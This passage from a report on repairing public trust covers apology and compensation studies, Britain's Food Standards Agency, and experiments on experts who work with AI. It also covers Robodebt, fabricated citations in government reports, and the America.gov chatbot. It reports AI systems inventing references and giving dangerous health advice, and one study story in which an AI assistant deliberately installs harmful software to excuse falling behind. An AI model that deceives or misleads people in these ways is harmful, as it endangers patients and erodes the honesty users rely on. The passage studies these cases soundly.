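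The second experiment measured what people did. Belgian psychology students watched another player, who was really a computer program, solve puzzles to earn money for a partner. The player did badly and blamed a lack of skill. Some students knew this was a lie, because they had already seen the player solve every puzzle when playing for its own money. All the students then chose whether to do their next task with this player or with the partner. Compensation made students more likely to choose the player who really lacked skill, but not the player who had lied.

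Haesevoets and colleagues tested observers who had lost nothing themselves, and the payments in the study fully covered the loss. No payment can fully make up for a permanently damaged pancreas, so compensation may restore less trust after a medical error. Compensation would still be worth paying, because injured patients need money for their care whether or not they trust the hospital again.

### Repairing the organisation

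Gillespie and Dietz argued in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009) that findings about trust between two people do not transfer well to organisations. They describe an organisation as a system of leaders, culture, strategy and procedures, with regulators and a public reputation around it. A serious failure usually has causes in several parts of that system. After a fire at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the first explanation was that individual employees had made mistakes. The official investigation also found management lapses, unclear responsibilities, poor maintenance and a lack of training. If BP had only apologised for the mistakes and dismissed the employees, these other faults would have remained.

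Gillespie and Dietz recommend four steps to repair trust. First, the organisation acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, stops any obvious danger and promises a full investigation. It does not guess at the causes, because a wrong guess would damage trust further. Second, it examines every part of the system and publishes what it finds. Third, it apologises for its share of the blame, offers reparations and makes reforms. Fourth, it checks whether the reforms worked and corrects those that didn't.

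Gillespie and Dietz argue that the whole system has to give consistent signals, so a staff course on honesty would achieve little at the clinic that earns a commission on refills. After an integrity failure, they also expect rules, monitoring and penalties to work better than displays of good character, which dishonest people can fake.

They think an organisation that publishes a thorough diagnosis of its failures may lose trust at first, because the diagnosis reveals faults that people had not known about. They predict that the credit for volunteering the information will outweigh this loss, and call for research to test the prediction.

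Their theory is also about employees, who can often see whether a reform is real, while patients mostly can't. Patients may be impressed by a new code of conduct that nobody follows, or ignore an important change in how a laboratory checks its results. Outside inspectors could help if patients have reason to trust them.

Other reviews agree that repair takes more than one measure. Bachmann, Gillespie and Priem (2015), in *Repairing Trust in Organizations and Institutions*, identify six mechanisms and conclude that none can be relied on alone. Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022), in *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, reviewed four decades of research. They count any rise in trust from its low point as repair, and a return to its earlier level as complete repair. By that definition, regaining 5% of the lost trust counts as repair, so a finding that some measure "repairs trust" may mean little.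 They also ask for more research on how people's sense of time affects repair.

#### What inquiries do

An inquiry's clearest benefit is finding out what needs fixing, as the one at Texas City did. Gillespie and Dietz cite its findings on the causes of the fire, which do not show whether the inquiry restored anyone's trust. To learn that, researchers would need to survey people before the failure, after it and again after the inquiry reported. The Dutch panel survey on Martin Selmayr's promotion came close, but its trust figures stop in June 2018, before the EU ombudsman reported.

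An inquiry can also clear an institution or its product, as investigators cleared the HPV vaccine in São Paulo and Japan. But Japan's government took years to recommend the vaccine again, so if inquiries restore trust, the effect probably depends partly on whether officials act on the findings.

### Britain's Food Standards Agency

Britain made a large reform after a food scandal and has years of survey data on what followed. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through British cattle in the 1980s. Ministers assured people that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that BSE was the likely cause of a fatal brain disease in humans. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both supporting farmers and keeping food safe, so people had good reason to wonder whose interests it put first. In April 2000 the government moved responsibility for food safety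 to a new Food Standards Agency.

Just Food, a trade news site, reported that 52% of people in the agency's first survey were not confident in the food safety measures then in place. The site later reported that concern about BSE fell from 61% in 2000 to 45% in 2002. Concern was down to 16% by March 2010, according to a survey of 2,111 adults for the agency (Atkinson, 2010, *Quarterly public attitudes tracker*).

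Confidence appears to have risen over the same period. In the 2010 survey, 59% were confident in the measures that all the responsible organisations were taking, compared with at most 48% in the agency's first survey. The figure for the agency itself was 63%. The Food Standards Agency's results for 2020 to early 2023 range from 76% to 85%, depending on the date and the question. The questions changed, so these figures can't show exactly how much confidence rose.

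The figures for trust look much worse, but the agency moved the trust question to a different survey in 2008, and Atkinson warns that the old and new results are not directly comparable. According to Hansard (2002), about 80% of people who had heard of the agency trusted it. In March 2010 only 50% did. Trust as measured by the new survey also rose from 44% to 50% in a single quarter, which Atkinson thinks was probably due to the survey's method.

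The agency asked two survey specialists why its trust figures had dropped and were so much lower than its confidence figures. Bryson and Purdon (2010), in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, pointed to the answer scales. Changing the questionnaire can apparently lower measured trust by a third. The confidence question offered five answers in words, while the trust question asked for a number from 1 to 7, with only the extremes labelled. Someone mildly satisfied with the agency might easily call themselves "fairly confident" and then choose a 4 for trust.

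A bigger problem is that these surveys began too late to show what share of the lost confidence was recovered. In 2002 an MP asked the government for the level of public confidence in food safety in every year since 1997–98. The minister's answer relied on the agency's own surveys, which started after the agency opened and contain no figure from before the BSE scandal or from the worst of it.

They also can't show how much the reform contributed. By 2010 BSE had almost disappeared from British cattle, so people had less to fear whoever was in charge. Many younger adults had little memory of the scandal. Only 5% of people aged 16 to 25 were concerned about BSE in 2010, although this age group also worried less about most other food issues. As with MMR coverage, public confidence can seem to recover partly because younger people replace those who lived through the scare.

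The reform was probably still worth making, because it removed an obvious conflict of interest and so gave people a better reason to trust official advice on food. The confidence figures are at least consistent with the public having noticed the change.

### Candour about a vaccine's drawbacks

The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* lists transparency, clear communication and independence from political influence as the main things that build trust in regulators. Transparency can reduce trust, though, when the facts are unwelcome.

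During the COVID-19 pandemic, Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes took part. Some participants read plain information about a vaccine's drawbacks, and others read vague reassurance. The plain information made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it left them with less trust.

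In an epidemic this is a dilemma, since people who refuse a good vaccine today may die before the extra trust helps them. Vague reassurance is a poor alternative, though, if it doesn't persuade people either. Candour also makes it harder to accuse an agency of hiding a vaccine's risks, as the Danish documentary did. But the experiments measured trust soon after people read the message, so they don't show whether the gain would last until the next scare.

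## What happens to trust in an expert who works with AI?

In the apology experiments, participants judged a single accused party, such as an accountant or an energy company. When a doctor works with an AI system, either can make a mistake, and the other may catch it or miss it. Patients usually can't tell which did what unless someone shows them.

### When the expert errs and the AI is right

Dennis Kim (not the Kim of the apology studies) led two experiments at Colorado State University on what happens when the human makes the mistake. In the first, reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, February 2026), 157 people played a student planning a semester's courses with a human adviser, following the conversation through screenshots. In about half the sessions, the student chose a course that broke the rules and the adviser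 did not notice at first.

In one version, advisers had no AI and found the mistake in a rule book. In another, they asked an AI assistant to check the plan. In a third, the assistant monitored the session and flagged the problem unprompted. Every student ended up with a valid schedule, and the AI was always right.

Participants then rated the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence on scales from 1 to 7. They also rated the adviser's overall trustworthiness from 1 to 100 and how likely they were to use the adviser again. Those who had seen an AI rated the AI too, and the adviser and AI as a team.

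The mistake lowered every rating of the adviser. It accounted for 15% of the variation in willingness to use the adviser again and 13% in perceived expertise, but only 6% in perceived integrity and 4% in perceived benevolence. That makes sense, since an oversight is better evidence about skill than about honesty. Without AI, overall trust averaged 85 after a faultless session and 64 after a mistake. When the adviser had asked the AI for help, the averages were 83 and 67. Ratings of the AI did not measurably change.

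The second experiment had higher stakes. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (September 2026) asked 166 people to watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot and imagine being the patient. In the faulty versions, the technician made two errors, such as losing sight of the vein or producing a poor image. Depending on the version, the technician checked the work in a reference book, asked an AI, or worked with an AI that monitored the whole scan and gave advice without being asked. Again the AI was always right and every scan ended well.

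The table gives participants' average willingness to use the expert again, from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Check on the expert's work | After a mistake | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course planning | no AI | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Course planning | adviser asks AI | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Course planning | AI monitors automatically | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Ultrasound | no AI | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Ultrasound | technician asks AI | 4.3 | 4.7 |
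| Ultrasound | AI monitors automatically | 4.9 | 6.2 |

There is no good evidence yet that automatic monitoring by AI protects an expert's reputation after a mistake. In the first experiment, the adviser lost two points after the mistake without AI and only 0.6 points with automatic monitoring. In the ultrasound experiment, the loss was larger with automatic monitoring, at more than one point compared with 0.5 points without AI. Each of these averages comes from fewer than 30 people, and the main statistical tests did not establish a difference in either direction.

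Automatic monitoring made the technician look more expert overall. Perceived expertise averaged 5.7 with it, 5.0 when the technician asked the AI and 4.6 without AI. A technician who made no mistakes but used the reference book scored 4.8, lower than the 5.3 for one who made two mistakes under automatic monitoring, probably because patients watched the first technician stop twice to look something up. In their comments, some participants saw asking the AI as a sign of uncertainty or inexperience, though others thought it conscientious.

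If that explanation is right, patients may be basing their trust on the wrong thing. A technician who stops to check when unsure is probably safer than one who carries on, and hiding the checks from patients would raise trust without making anyone more trustworthy.

Kim and colleagues then combined the two experiments, for a total of 323 people.

| Rating of the expert | After a mistake | No mistake | Variation the mistake accounts for |
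|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.8 | 9% |
| Integrity (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5% |
| Benevolence (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 2% |
| Willingness to use again (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.6 | 8% |
| Overall trust (1 to 100) | 68 | 79 | 6% |

Among people who had seen an AI, the mistake accounted for 5% to 7% of the variation in three measures of trust in the expert. It accounted for at most 0.1% of the variation in the same measures of trust in the AI. The team's ratings fell a little, but the drop could easily be due to chance. The gap between the effects on the expert and the AI is wide, but the researchers did not formally test it.

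These experiments can't show that people hold the human responsible whatever happens, because the human made all the errors and the AI was always right. It is sensible to lose trust in whoever made the mistake. Neither experiment measured whom participants blamed. The flat ratings of the AI are also less surprising given that, in the ultrasound video, it either caught an error or correctly confirmed that there was none, so participants saw it perform well either way.

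### When the AI errs

Some of the best evidence on AI errors comes from research on lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors and judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. According to Penn State, jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the problem than when the AI had spotted it. If the AI had spotted it, the radiologist could be worse off than with no AI.

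The jurors' reasoning seems fair, because bleeding that a good AI also missed was probably hard to see. Telling jurors the AI's error rate also helped the radiologist, perhaps because it is more reasonable to overrule a system that is often wrong.

In a follow-up published in 2026, jurors were more lenient when the radiologist had read the scan twice. The medical news site AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

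However, jurors' verdicts don't measure trust, because someone can think a radiologist should not pay damages and still want a different one next time. Outside the courtroom, doctors seem to get less sympathy. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a plan for a study of AI in facial surgery, summarises surveys in which the public mostly holds doctors responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while doctors more often blame developers and institutions. Personal experience may matter too. In *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, patients said whom they would blame if an AI missed a cancer. Those who had previously had an abnormal mammogram had 1.7 times the odds of choosing the hospital or the radiologist who endorsed the result, rather than the developer or everyone involved.

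The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the human operator nearest to a system, who takes the blame when it fails despite only partly controlling it, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. A doctor who signs off on hundreds of AI readings a day could easily be in that position.

How much people blame the human closest to a harm depends partly on who else was involved. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested this with stories about harm involving a person and an AI system. When the story also included a negligent developer, participants held the person less responsible, but their view of the AI hardly changed. They judged the developer about as harshly for skipping safety tests as for ignoring the results to make money. Many people would consider the second worse, so here again an integrity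 failure did not clearly do more damage than carelessness. But the AI also acted more independently in one of these two stories than in the other, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's conduct.

If the same thing happens after a real error, the doctor's reputation may depend on whether journalists investigate the company that made the AI. Unlike real scandals, most experiments fix in advance who can be blamed.

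#### Does the institution get the blame?

Findings differ on how much people blame institutions when AI is involved in a harm. *From Assistance to Autonomy* reports that medical institutions attract more blame when an adverse event involves AI. Earlier studies found that people blame service robots less than the firms that use them. But in research on brand scandals, people were more forgiving of a company when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, based on publicised AI failures, in which participants saw more wrongdoing by the AI but not by the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

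Some of these findings are compatible, since people could blame a firm more than its robot and still blame it less than if an employee had done the same thing. The findings on medical institutions and on companies do seem to conflict, possibly because people expect a hospital to supervise its tools more closely than a shop does. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly.

### Do people give up on an AI after it errs?

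Psychologists have compared experts' judgement with formulas since the 1950s. The best-known finding about mistakes comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who reported in 2015 that people were about equally willing to rely on an algorithm and on a person before seeing either perform. After seeing both make errors, people lost more confidence in the algorithm, even when it was more accurate. This became known as algorithm aversion.

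Later research made it look much less universal. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice when estimating a number. In 2021 Berger and colleagues found that people did not punish an algorithm's errors more than a person's if the algorithm could learn from its mistakes. That condition may be hard to meet in medicine. According to the 2025 review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, patients in two studies felt that a human can learn from past mistakes in a way that AI cannot.

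The kind of error an AI makes also affects trust in it. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) argues that people judge an AI as they would judge a person, and so read a lot into its failures on tasks that humans find easy. A person who can't count the letters in a word probably can't interpret a blood test, but an AI system may well be able to. A health chatbot could lose a patient's trust through a silly mistake that has no bearing on its medical advice, or gain too much trust by answering a question that humans find hard.

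Seeing an AI perform well can considerably reduce people's aversion to its advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* compared advice on moral dilemmas from human experts and from GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Participants initially preferred to get advice from the AI in 27% of the dilemmas, which rose to 47% after they saw how good its advice was. When the researchers hid the source, the figure was 54%, so some aversion remained, but most of the original gap had closed.

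Aversion to AI advice in an experiment may also have little effect on what people do at home. A third of the recent users Gallup surveyed distrusted the health information they had asked AI for. In the older experiments, participants could usually choose a human instead at no extra cost, but someone who can't afford a doctor doesn't have that option.

### Does one failure damage trust in other systems?

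The largest set of experiments on spillover concerns government agencies. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one study, participants read a news article about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, which was true, and others read that a person had.

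Participants then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would be to get such calculations wrong. The average rating was 5.3 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.8 for the person. The gap was similar in a nationally representative sample and among people with a background in computing.

Nobody in this comparison rated Kentucky's algorithm without first reading about a failure, so the gap might exist simply because people expect algorithms to make more errors. In a later study that addresses much of this problem, Longoni and colleagues told some participants that the algorithms had little in common. Their rating of the second algorithm fell from 5.3 to 4.6, about the same as the rating for a person. Telling participants this should not have closed the gap if a general dislike of algorithms had caused it, so people apparently assume that AI systems are much alike.

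That assumption was often wrong when Longoni and colleagues ran these experiments, because agencies built their own systems or bought them from different suppliers. It may be more reasonable now. If two hospitals' assistants run on the same company's model, a dangerous answer from one is evidence about the other.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether one assistant's wrongdoing lowers people's opinions of other assistants, as error does. Their participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately installed harmful software as an excuse for falling behind on its work. In the first experiment, the 720 participants thought worse of chatbot assistants in general after reading about the chatbot, and worse of human assistants after reading about the person. The two effects did not clearly differ.

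In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and every participant rated both AIs in general and humans in general. One bad AI damaged the reputation of all AIs, but one bad human did not do the same to all humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It may partly reflect the choice of groups, because "all humans" includes the participant and everyone they love. A patient deceived by a doctor is more likely to become suspicious of doctors than of all humans, and the first experiment is closer to that situation.

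Both sets of experiments used written stories. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks. After one algorithm performed badly, people were less willing to use other, unrelated ones, which the researchers called the "one bad apple" effect. Spillover between AI systems is probably real, since it also appears when people see the errors for themselves, though most of the measured effects are modest.

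#### From the system to the agency

There is less evidence that an AI failure damages trust in public institutions. Longoni and colleagues found some effect on people's intentions. After reading about an algorithm's failure, parents were less inclined to apply for cash assistance than after reading about a person's failure, by about one point on a 7-point scale.

In another of their studies, 200 people read that an algorithm or an employee had failed at preventing child abuse for the police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They then rated how much they would trust Rhode Island's police if they used an algorithm or a person for the same work. Trust averaged 2.5 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.0 for the person. The difference is very large, but probably not all of it is spillover, because many people would object to an algorithm handling child abuse cases even if none had ever failed. The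 study had no group for measuring how many.

AI may reduce trust in government even without a failure. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people read about the use of AI in taxation, welfare and policing. Some read that the government had come to depend on AI, that the decisions were hard to examine, or that they were hard to challenge. These descriptions reduced trust in the institution and made people feel they had less control. If the descriptions are accurate, this reaction is reasonable, because someone who can't challenge a wrong decision has less reason to rely on whoever makes it.

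Longoni and colleagues also found that when a person oversaw an algorithm, its failure no longer reduced trust in other algorithms. Participants rated the chance of another error at 4.3, compared with 5.4 for an algorithm without oversight. This supports keeping a doctor in charge of medical AI. But the doctor may then become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the AI's errors, and that may be part of why oversight protects trust in other AI systems.

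### Telling patients about the AI

A doctor who uses AI can lose patients' trust even when no one makes a mistake. The effect predates chatbots. A 2013 study found that patients thought less of doctors who used a computer program to help with a diagnosis.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its stated source. People told that it came from an AI, or from a doctor working with one, rated it less reliable and less empathetic than people told that it came from a doctor alone, and they were less willing to follow it. If the advice is good, this reaction could harm patients, who may ignore it because of its stated source.

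People also think less of doctors who say they use AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, an experiment from October 2026, 1,030 people looked at advertisements for invented family doctors. Doctors who said they used AI seemed less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and fewer people wanted an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, although one might expect young people to be more comfortable with AI. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because a promise never to use AI could itself attract patients, and most doctors say nothing on the subject.

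In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) also found that people trusted a doctor less when they knew the doctor used AI, even in a supporting role. Chen and Cui suggest that hands-on experience with AI can increase trust, but people who merely said they knew a lot about AI reacted worse than others to a doctor who used it.

In the ultrasound experiment, the technician with automatic AI got the best ratings, which seems to contradict these findings. Two differences probably explain this. Participants watched the AI do its job correctly, while those in the disclosure studies saw little more than a label. The technician without AI also had to keep consulting a book. People may distrust a doctor's use of AI more when they only hear about it than when they see it, much as participants in the moral advice study viewed GPT-4 more favorably after reading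 its answers.

Doctors would take a risk by hiding their use of AI, even though these results give them a reason to. In the disclosure studies, participants learned about the AI at the start. A patient who finds out a year later, perhaps after an error, also learns that the doctor concealed it, and may react as the students did to the accountant's false denial. Researchers have mostly measured the small loss of trust when doctors tell patients about the AI, not the possibly larger loss when patients discover that it was hidden.

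Patients differ on whether they want to know that their doctor used AI. In interviews and focus groups for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber and said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A doctor can satisfy both by mentioning the AI briefly and explaining more to those who ask.

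### What the experiments leave out

There is much more evidence on how people feel about a doctor who uses AI than about a scientist or a public health agency that does. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, has no separate category for science in its list of topics. Nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys, 12% used experiments within a survey, and more than a quarter covered the United States.

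Almost all the experiments above measured trust once, minutes after people read a story or watched a video. The drop in Spaniards' trust after the Bárcenas story shrank considerably within about three months. Reactions to an AI error might fade just as quickly, or they might grow if errors continue. Kim and colleagues mention a study of financial advice in which trust fell sharply after a conspicuous error and partly recovered as people kept using the system, but such studies are rare.

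Few of the experiments asked about an institution that participants depend on. Longoni and colleagues used real states and counties but usually excluded people who lived in the states concerned. This avoided confusion among those who knew the real story, but it also removed the people with the most at stake. The Colorado participants rated the technician, the AI and the two together, but not the hospital. A patient might forgive the technician and the AI and still decide not to return to a hospital that lets such things happen.

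Nobody in these experiments was hurt, either, because researchers can't ethically let an AI miss a real blood clot to see what the patient thinks afterwards. The Colorado participants were paid $4.50 for about 15 minutes, and each saw a scan that ended well. An online experiment can't reproduce the fear parents felt for their own children in the Dengvaxia scare, and such fear may change whom people blame and how long they stay away.

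## What have AI errors and manipulation done to trust so far?

Real AI failures involve harm and dependence that experiments leave out, but hardly anyone has measured trust just before and just after one. The evidence is better on who answered for each failure and what they corrected.

### Two benefits scandals from before modern AI

The best-documented failures involved much simpler automation. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no machine learning. A computer program took a benefit claimant's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half, the program would show A$1,000 of income in each fortnight, including those when the student had none, and the government would demand money back. The government unlawfully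 claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people this way.

A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that officials had misled the ombudsman investigating the scheme, so the failure was one of integrity as well as design. The government had already abandoned the method, repaid the money and settled a class action, and the prime minister had apologised in parliament.

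It is hard to say what this did to trust, because the Australian government's regular survey of trust in public services began only in 2019, years after the first debt letters went out. British officials also started measuring trust in food safety too late to know how much had been lost.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. The model counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the country's data protection authority later ruled discriminatory. The worst of the harm, though, came from officials applying a separate rule that could make parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

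A parliamentary committee exposed this in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each, although many waited years for a full settlement. Dutch trust in the government and parliament fell steeply in 2021, but from a pandemic high, and that year also brought a curfew and a record-long struggle to form a new government. The scandal probably contributed to the fall, but national polls can't show how much.

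In both countries, people mainly blamed ministers and officials rather than the software. That may be a poor guide to what happens when a chatbot gives bad advice, because these systems helped make decisions that people could not ignore.

### Invented references

In 2025, Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review, which included an invented quotation from a Robodebt court case. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist, including a book that its supposed author had never written. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and it agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations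 had not changed.

Deloitte's Canadian firm had similar trouble with a C$1.6 million plan for health staffing in Newfoundland and Labrador. In November 2025 The Independent, a local news site, reported at least four false citations in the plan. The firm said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations.

The best-known case is the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, published in May 2025 by a US government commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The report had more than 500 footnotes, and NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, found that at least seven of the cited papers did not exist. The commission credited the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes with a paper on teenage anxiety that she had not written. Some researchers whose papers were real said the report misrepresented their work.

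The Washington Post found that some web links in the footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves, which is strong evidence that someone had used the software. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues". The health department replaced the faulty references and said the substance of the report was unchanged. Officials did not say at the time whether staff had used AI.

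Citing a paper that doesn't exist is more serious than a formatting issue such as a wrong page number. Few parents will look up the footnotes in a report on children's health, and they may reasonably assume that somebody else has checked them. Here nobody had done so properly before publication. Readers therefore have good reason to trust the whole report less, even if some of its recommendations are right. Playing down the errors gives people a reason to doubt the department's honesty as well as its competence.

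In all three cases, critics blamed the organisation whose name was on the report. OpenAI received little of the blame, probably because whoever publishes a report is clearly responsible for checking its references. Nobody appears to have measured how any of these reports affected trust. KFF's polls on the CDC cover the months around the MAHA report, but too much else happened to American health agencies that year to isolate the report's effect.

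### Wrong health advice

Responsibility was harder to settle when an American charity's chatbot gave dangerous advice. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association was about to close its telephone helpline and was offering a chatbot called Tessa. Users reported that it had suggested cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day, which could be very harmful to someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down within days.

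Tessa had originally given only answers that experts had written in advance, but Cass, the company that ran it, had since added generative AI. The charity said it had not known about this, while the head of Cass said the change was part of their contract. Either way, the people asking for help thought they were getting the charity's advice, and nobody at the charity had checked what the new software might tell them.

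In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that Google's AI summaries had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said most of these patients need the opposite, since they struggle to keep up their weight and may become too weak for treatment. Another summary listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex and other factors, so someone with serious liver disease might have thought they were healthy. Google removed the summaries for some liver searches, but *The Guardian* found that slightly different wording still produced them. Google disputed parts of the reporting and said most of its summaries were accurate.

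These individual failures don't show how common bad advice is. The most widely reported attempt to find out was an audit by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues in the journal *BMJ Open*. In February 2025 they asked each of five public chatbots 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026).

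The chatbots did best on vaccines, but the experts still rated 11 of those 50 answers (22%) problematic. According to epocrates, the chatbots almost never declined to answer, even when a question implied an unsafe treatment, and none produced a fully accurate list of references. A confident tone or a long list of sources would therefore have done little to help a patient spot the bad answers.

The audit probably makes chatbots look worse than they are in ordinary use, because Tiller's team chose subjects on which misinformation is common. Other questions can give very different results. In an earlier study mentioned in Newsday (2026), ChatGPT was 88% accurate on 50 questions about knee replacement. The chatbots in the audit are also several generations old, so the audit's figure of half is a poor estimate of how often current ones go wrong.

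People can also misreport findings without AI. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* says that roughly 20% of the incorrect answers in one study, apparently this audit, were potentially dangerous. In the audit, about 20% of all answers were highly problematic, which is about 40% of the problematic ones.

### America.gov

The US government has begun to put such systems on its own websites. Early in 2026, a federal nutrition site was directing visitors to the public version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok had been the least accurate of the five in Tiller's audit a year earlier. GovExec (2026) asked the White House and the health and agriculture departments why they had chosen Grok and what guardrails were in place, but none answered those questions.

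On 29 September 2026 the White House launched a much more ambitious service, America.gov. It answers questions using about 29,000 government websites and links to its sources, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026). The White House's National Design Studio built the service and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. It uses Google's Gemini as well as Grok. From 2027 people should be able to use it to apply for services such as Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.

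#### What it tells people about health

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026), an infectious disease specialist and CBS News medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects. The chatbot got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

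A chatbot of this kind can give a wrong answer by misreporting its source. Suppose a government page recommends a vaccine at 12 months and the chatbot gives the age as 12 years. A parent who follows the link can see that the mistake is the chatbot's.

A chatbot can also repeat its source accurately when the source is wrong, as the CDC now is about vaccines and autism. A parent who checks the link will find that the CDC's position matches the chatbot's answer, and may trust the answer more. A chatbot that reported its sources more accurately would only make this worse, because the error is in the CDC's advice.

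Government websites can also carry old and new advice at the same time. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) used the chatbot to check Trump's claim that the United States was requiring 72 "jabs" for children. The chatbot replied that there was no such requirement, and that CDC materials describe protecting children from 14 diseases before age two. The government's reduced schedule covers only 11, so the answer may have come from an older page. If so, it was out of date as a summary of policy but had more evidence behind it than the new schedule.

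On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy told a conference that AI can give patients "a second opinion that is much better informed than any doctor". America.gov can't give a second opinion on the CDC's advice, because it draws only on official sources. A worried parent would do better to ask a paediatrician, or a chatbot that also uses independent medical sources.

#### Answers that changed without notice

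A government can also change a chatbot's answers without telling anyone. Reporters noticed the America.gov chatbot's answers changing within hours of its launch. Weissert (2026) describes tests by the Associated Press in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, and Lotz (2026) describes tests by the news site Axios in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*. The Straits Times also published a report from the news agency AFP, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

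| When | Reported by | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at first | Weissert | fraud in the 2020 election | answered, contradicting Trump |
| 29 September, while Trump was speaking | Weissert | the 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and convictions | no answer to "political questions" |
| 29 September, morning | Legum | whether grocery prices had fallen sharply | answered, contradicting Trump |
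| 29 September, afternoon | Legum | the same | no answer |
| 29 September, evening | Legum | similar questions | answered again |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Lotz | the 2020 election, the Capitol attack, Obama's birthplace | no answer for Lotz, though some colleagues got answers on the election |
| 30 September | The Straits Times | fraud in the 2020 election | no answer |
| 30 September | The Straits Times | whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | answered, contradicting Trump |
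| 30 September, late afternoon | Lotz | the same questions as in the morning | answered again |

Nobody outside the government has established whether a person made the change, or who it was. Legum writes that the administration made the site less useful, and the headline on Weissert's article blames the White House, but neither piece gives evidence beyond the site's answers. AFP reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the guardrails.

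The inconsistent answers could have innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a question about an election result may be close to what the model treats as too political, so it sometimes answers and sometimes doesn't. Gemini and Grok may also handle such questions differently. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, which could explain why people got different results at the same time.

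It seems more likely that someone changed the chatbot's instructions or filters on the first day, perhaps more than once, than that its responses varied by chance alone. The Associated Press and Legum each got answers at first and none later. If the model had been inconsistent from the start, reporters should have seen a mix of answers and refusals in the first hours. The change could have come from the White House, the design studio, the GSA or one of the two companies.

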